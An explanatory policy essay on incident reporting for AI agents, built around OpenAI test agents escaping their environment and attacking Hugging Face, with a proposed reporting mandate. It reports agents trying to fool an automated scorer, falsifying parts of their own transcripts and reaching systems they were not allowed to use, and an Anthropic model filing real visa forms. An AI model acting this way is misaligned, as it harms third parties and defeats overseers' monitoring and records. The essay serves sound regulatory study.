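In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. The break-in injured nobody and disrupted no essential service, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test. Lawyers still disagree about whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident.

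### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the May entry comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
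| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

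Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Forlini's dates suggest that the internal alert led to the discovery. But the California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be partly true. The difference matters to anyone judging OpenAI's monitoring. If OpenAI had been required to report when it first heard of the event, and from whom, one answer would be on record.

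Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices under terms set out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. It could also redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators report that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement while drafting.

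Even this limited investigation corrected Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were after the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A form that required a definitive cause in July would probably have recorded the wrong motive. But the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report couldn't show whether staff should have stopped the agents in May.

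### Which rules required a report

California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the breach within 15 days if it was a "critical safety incident". On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the state office that receives these reports, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The breach did so little harm that it could qualify only as the law's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Arnold and Llerena examined the wording of that provision in July.

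They thought the breach might count as deception, although nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. It also arguably happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not whether its models would attack a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. That requirement is probably why the breach fell below the threshold.

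SB 53's definition works badly because it made the report depend on facts that only an investigation could establish. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August. The best evidence of deception did not appear until 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications.

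The state office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That position is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but less reasonable for hundreds of agents attacking another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law use essentially the same definition but set shorter deadlines, so they would have changed only how quickly OpenAI had to report, if it had to report at all. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met this definition.

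OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, though it arguably didn't have to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, and the breach caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or obvious serious harm to property. But European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that this one was reportable. The guidance isn't binding, so it remains unsettled whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

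A company may sensibly report an incident even when it doubts that it has to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) makes this point about a separate report, on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, so an unnecessary report is a small burden compared with the fine it could prevent. Reporting still carries some risk, since the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

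Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A bill in Congress would require them to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill would probably have covered the breach, but a developer could still argue about whether its model was evading oversight or just pursuing its task.

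In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The federal guidance published the next day is voluntary, but its definition of a control incident fits the breach well and applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Michael's process will need to define when "immediately" begins. OpenAI announced its role within about a day of finding the evidence, but more than two months after it first detected irregular activity.

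### What disclosure cost OpenAI

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to those practices, make the defendants give up the profits from any violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

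Much of the case relies on what OpenAI published or allowed others to publish. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the numbers of agents in the complaint match those of Wijk and colleagues, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of neglecting monitoring that its own safety framework called for. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites two later OpenAI publications, one on agents that could disable monitoring and another on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that every major AI lab has the same problem.

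But the most damaging figure came from OpenAI, which told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, which may be why he quotes its publications so heavily.

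OpenAI's publications made the case easier to write, so a cynical reporting organisation could conclude, with some justification, that it should publish less. However, the gap between 80 and 27 would not exist if OpenAI had disclosed all the incidents. The civil penalties may also be fairly small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations very differently, and an order restricting OpenAI's tests might cost it far more.

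The two sides also disagree about the cause. A hospital often gains by leaving AI out of its explanation, but OpenAI has the opposite incentive. Everyone knows that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can gain by emphasising their unexpected behaviour over its own decisions. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable once OpenAI chose to test dangerous models without proper oversight. The agents' behaviour and OpenAI's decisions were both real causes. OpenAI hasn't blamed the agents alone, since it has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

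### Anthropic's twenty visa applications

Anthropic reported a much less harmful incident without a victim prompting it. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government what had happened.

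Anthropic's report is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could probably have stayed silent at little risk, whereas OpenAI reported after Hugging Face had already made the incident public. Anthropic may also have had other motives, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors can sue a company over problems it hid. It also did not report quickly, disclosing the applications in October.

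Companies that are candid about small incidents can still face legal trouble. In November four organisations sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists among its examples the false police tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic itself had disclosed.

Other companies have waited until they had a complete account, or until somebody asked. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a health statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Nearly two months after its Gemini model hacked three companies, Google disclosed the event when a newspaper asked for comment. Both delays are reasons for a short first notice that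 goes to a named office and doesn't have to explain the cause.

### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

In its September brief, GovAI used the Hugging Face breach to argue for seven changes. The right-hand column lists the objections that developers or their critics seem most likely to raise.

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Regulators would receive too many reports |
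| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Reports would reveal unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Few people are qualified, and they would see trade secrets |
| Require more reliable identification of agents | An escaped agent can leave its identifier off |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Storage is costly, and the data would attract thieves |
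| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies could escape responsibility |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Shared lessons could help attackers and competitors |

The burden on OpenAI would be modest. At 20 hours each, full reports on 80 incidents would take 1,600 hours, less than one employee's working year. The four organisations suing the AI companies refer to thousands of events under investigation across the industry, and 3,000 full reports would take 60,000 hours, or more than thirty people working for a year. Developers could staff that, but a state office would struggle to read so many reports, so developers should report near misses in short notices instead.

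Security is a more serious objection, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later when rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The regulator can also inspect the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises, as METR did, and keep it out of the report.

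Developers will also defend their trade secrets in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that makes developers reveal their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A confidential report to a regulator reveals much less than publication does, but secrecy leaves everyone else with less evidence. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only thirty in the public version. A regulator should see all the extracts, and the public version should state what is missing.

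### A one-page mandate

The mandate below puts together the earlier choices about triggers, penalties, protection, wording and checks, and adapts them to AI agents.

1. **Notice within 24 hours.** A developer or deployer files a notice when its records show, or anybody alleges, that an AI agent reached a computer outside its approved list or interfered with monitoring. It does the same when any AI system was in use before a death or serious injury. The notice gives the system, version, time and events, but no cause. The clock starts when the information arrives from any source, even if nobody has verified it.
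2. **Full report within 15 days.** This is due if an agent entered somebody else's computer without permission, if anyone died or suffered serious injury, or if the regulator asks. It follows the three-part model form. The recorded facts include the agent's instructions, any safeguards that staff had switched off, and earlier warnings.
3. **Final report within 90 days.** The reporter updates its assessment of the causes and sets out its repairs. An investigator whom the regulator chooses, and an industry levy pays, reports separately.
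4. **Quarterly return.** Every developer states how many events it assessed and how many it judged not reportable, even if the answer is zero.
5. **Penalties.** The regulator punishes silence and provably false statements, whether they hide AI's part or exaggerate it. It sets the penalty from the harm and the chance of discovery, and can suspend the activity. Honest estimates and prompt corrections carry no penalty.
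6. **Protection.** A prompt and complete report earns a lower fine whatever cause it names. Nobody may use the reporter's assessment of causes in a damages suit, unless the reporter knew it was false. Logs and public statements remain available to the courts.
7. **Checks.** Reporters preserve their logs and send the regulator a daily code that would reveal later changes. Victims report separately, and a second team re-examines one investigation in five.

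### The breach under this mandate

If the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI's three filings would be due on 21 July, 4 August and 18 October.

| Deadline | What OpenAI files | What it might leave out | What would expose the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 21 July | Model versions, times, and the outside computers that agents reached | Earlier activity, and victims other than Hugging Face | Victims' logs, and network and cloud companies' records |
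| Day 15, 4 August | The agents' instructions, disabled safeguards, earlier alerts, and possible factors | Instructions or decisions that made the attack more likely | Preserved records, staff interviews and whistleblowers |
| Day 90, 18 October | Updated causes, planned repairs, and other incidents with the same cause | Incidents that nobody outside the company knows about | Quarterly returns, and answers to other authorities |

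The notice on day 1 would add little to what OpenAI announced that day. The larger gain would have come earlier if the irregular activity in May included an agent reaching an unapproved computer. OpenAI would then have owed a notice two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the regulator could have asked for a full report.

A separate report from Hugging Face would also help readers interpret OpenAI's. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI may have meant only its own customers. A form with a question about effects on anyone's data would remove the ambiguity.

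By day 15, OpenAI would have to list the agents' behaviour alongside its own choices. It could rate the agents' pursuit of an unauthorised goal and the failure of its monitoring as each over 90% likely to have contributed. It might rate the difficulty of the tasks as 50–90% likely to have contributed, because it found that agents behaved worst when given a potentially impossible task and a lot of time. It would also have to supply its researchers' instructions to the agents, which Forlini notes were missing from its published report.

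Ninety days may not be enough to find the root cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that METR accepts this could take months. The final report should therefore allow "not yet known" as the cause, with a date for the next update. By then OpenAI would also have filed notices for any of the other 80 or so incidents that met the trigger. If it had filed only 27, Bonta's office could have compared that number with the company's answers to his subpoena.

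The mandate would not have prevented California's lawsuit. Bonta is enforcing state law over public promises and unsafe practices, but the mandate's protection covers damages suits and the regulator's own fine. A developer that mainly fears an attorney general would gain little from being candid. The legislature could extend the protection to state penalties, but only for the developer's assessment of causes. If the protection also covered the number of incidents or the dates of earlier warnings, it would shield the facts a company is most likely to hide.

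A developer could avoid the trigger by putting the entire internet on an agent's approved list, so the rule should treat a computer as unapproved whenever its owner hasn't agreed to the access. The logs need protection from the agents as well as from the company. Some agents in this case falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a separate system that the agents can't reach should record what they do.

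Investigators would be harder to supply. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A levy could replace the credits but could not quickly produce more qualified investigators.

### A small clinic with poor logs

Suppose a two-doctor clinic rents the triage software and runs it on a shared tablet that deletes records after a week. A patient with chest pain waits too long and suffers lasting heart damage. Three weeks later, her daughter complains that the software delayed her mother's treatment.

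The reporting period starts with the complaint, so on day 1 the clinic files the time of the visit and the injury. It doesn't know which version of the software was running. By day 15 it still can't show how the software ranked the patient, because the tablet has deleted the record and the receptionist only vaguely remembers a low ranking. The clinic answers "unknown" to most of the form. Those answers may be honest, but a clinic that had deleted the record on purpose would file the same report.

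If the software runs on the developer's servers, the developer's separate report may supply the ranking and version. The developer might be tempted to leave out similar errors at other clinics, but those clinics' notices could reveal them. By day 90, though, the investigator may have only the developer's logs and the receptionist's memory, and the developer would rather blame the clinic.

A clinic worth $500,000 can't pay a penalty large enough to deter it from hiding a serious injury, so it is better to make developers keep the logs and send the notices for small customers, and to ask the clinic only about the patient and what its staff did. But the regulator would then depend on developers for most of the evidence against them.

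If the clinic had downloaded a free model and run it on its own computer, no developer would hold a second set of logs, so the report would depend on the clinic's records and on somebody complaining. Exempting small deployers would spare them paperwork they can't complete, but would give larger organisations a reason to run risky systems through small subsidiaries.
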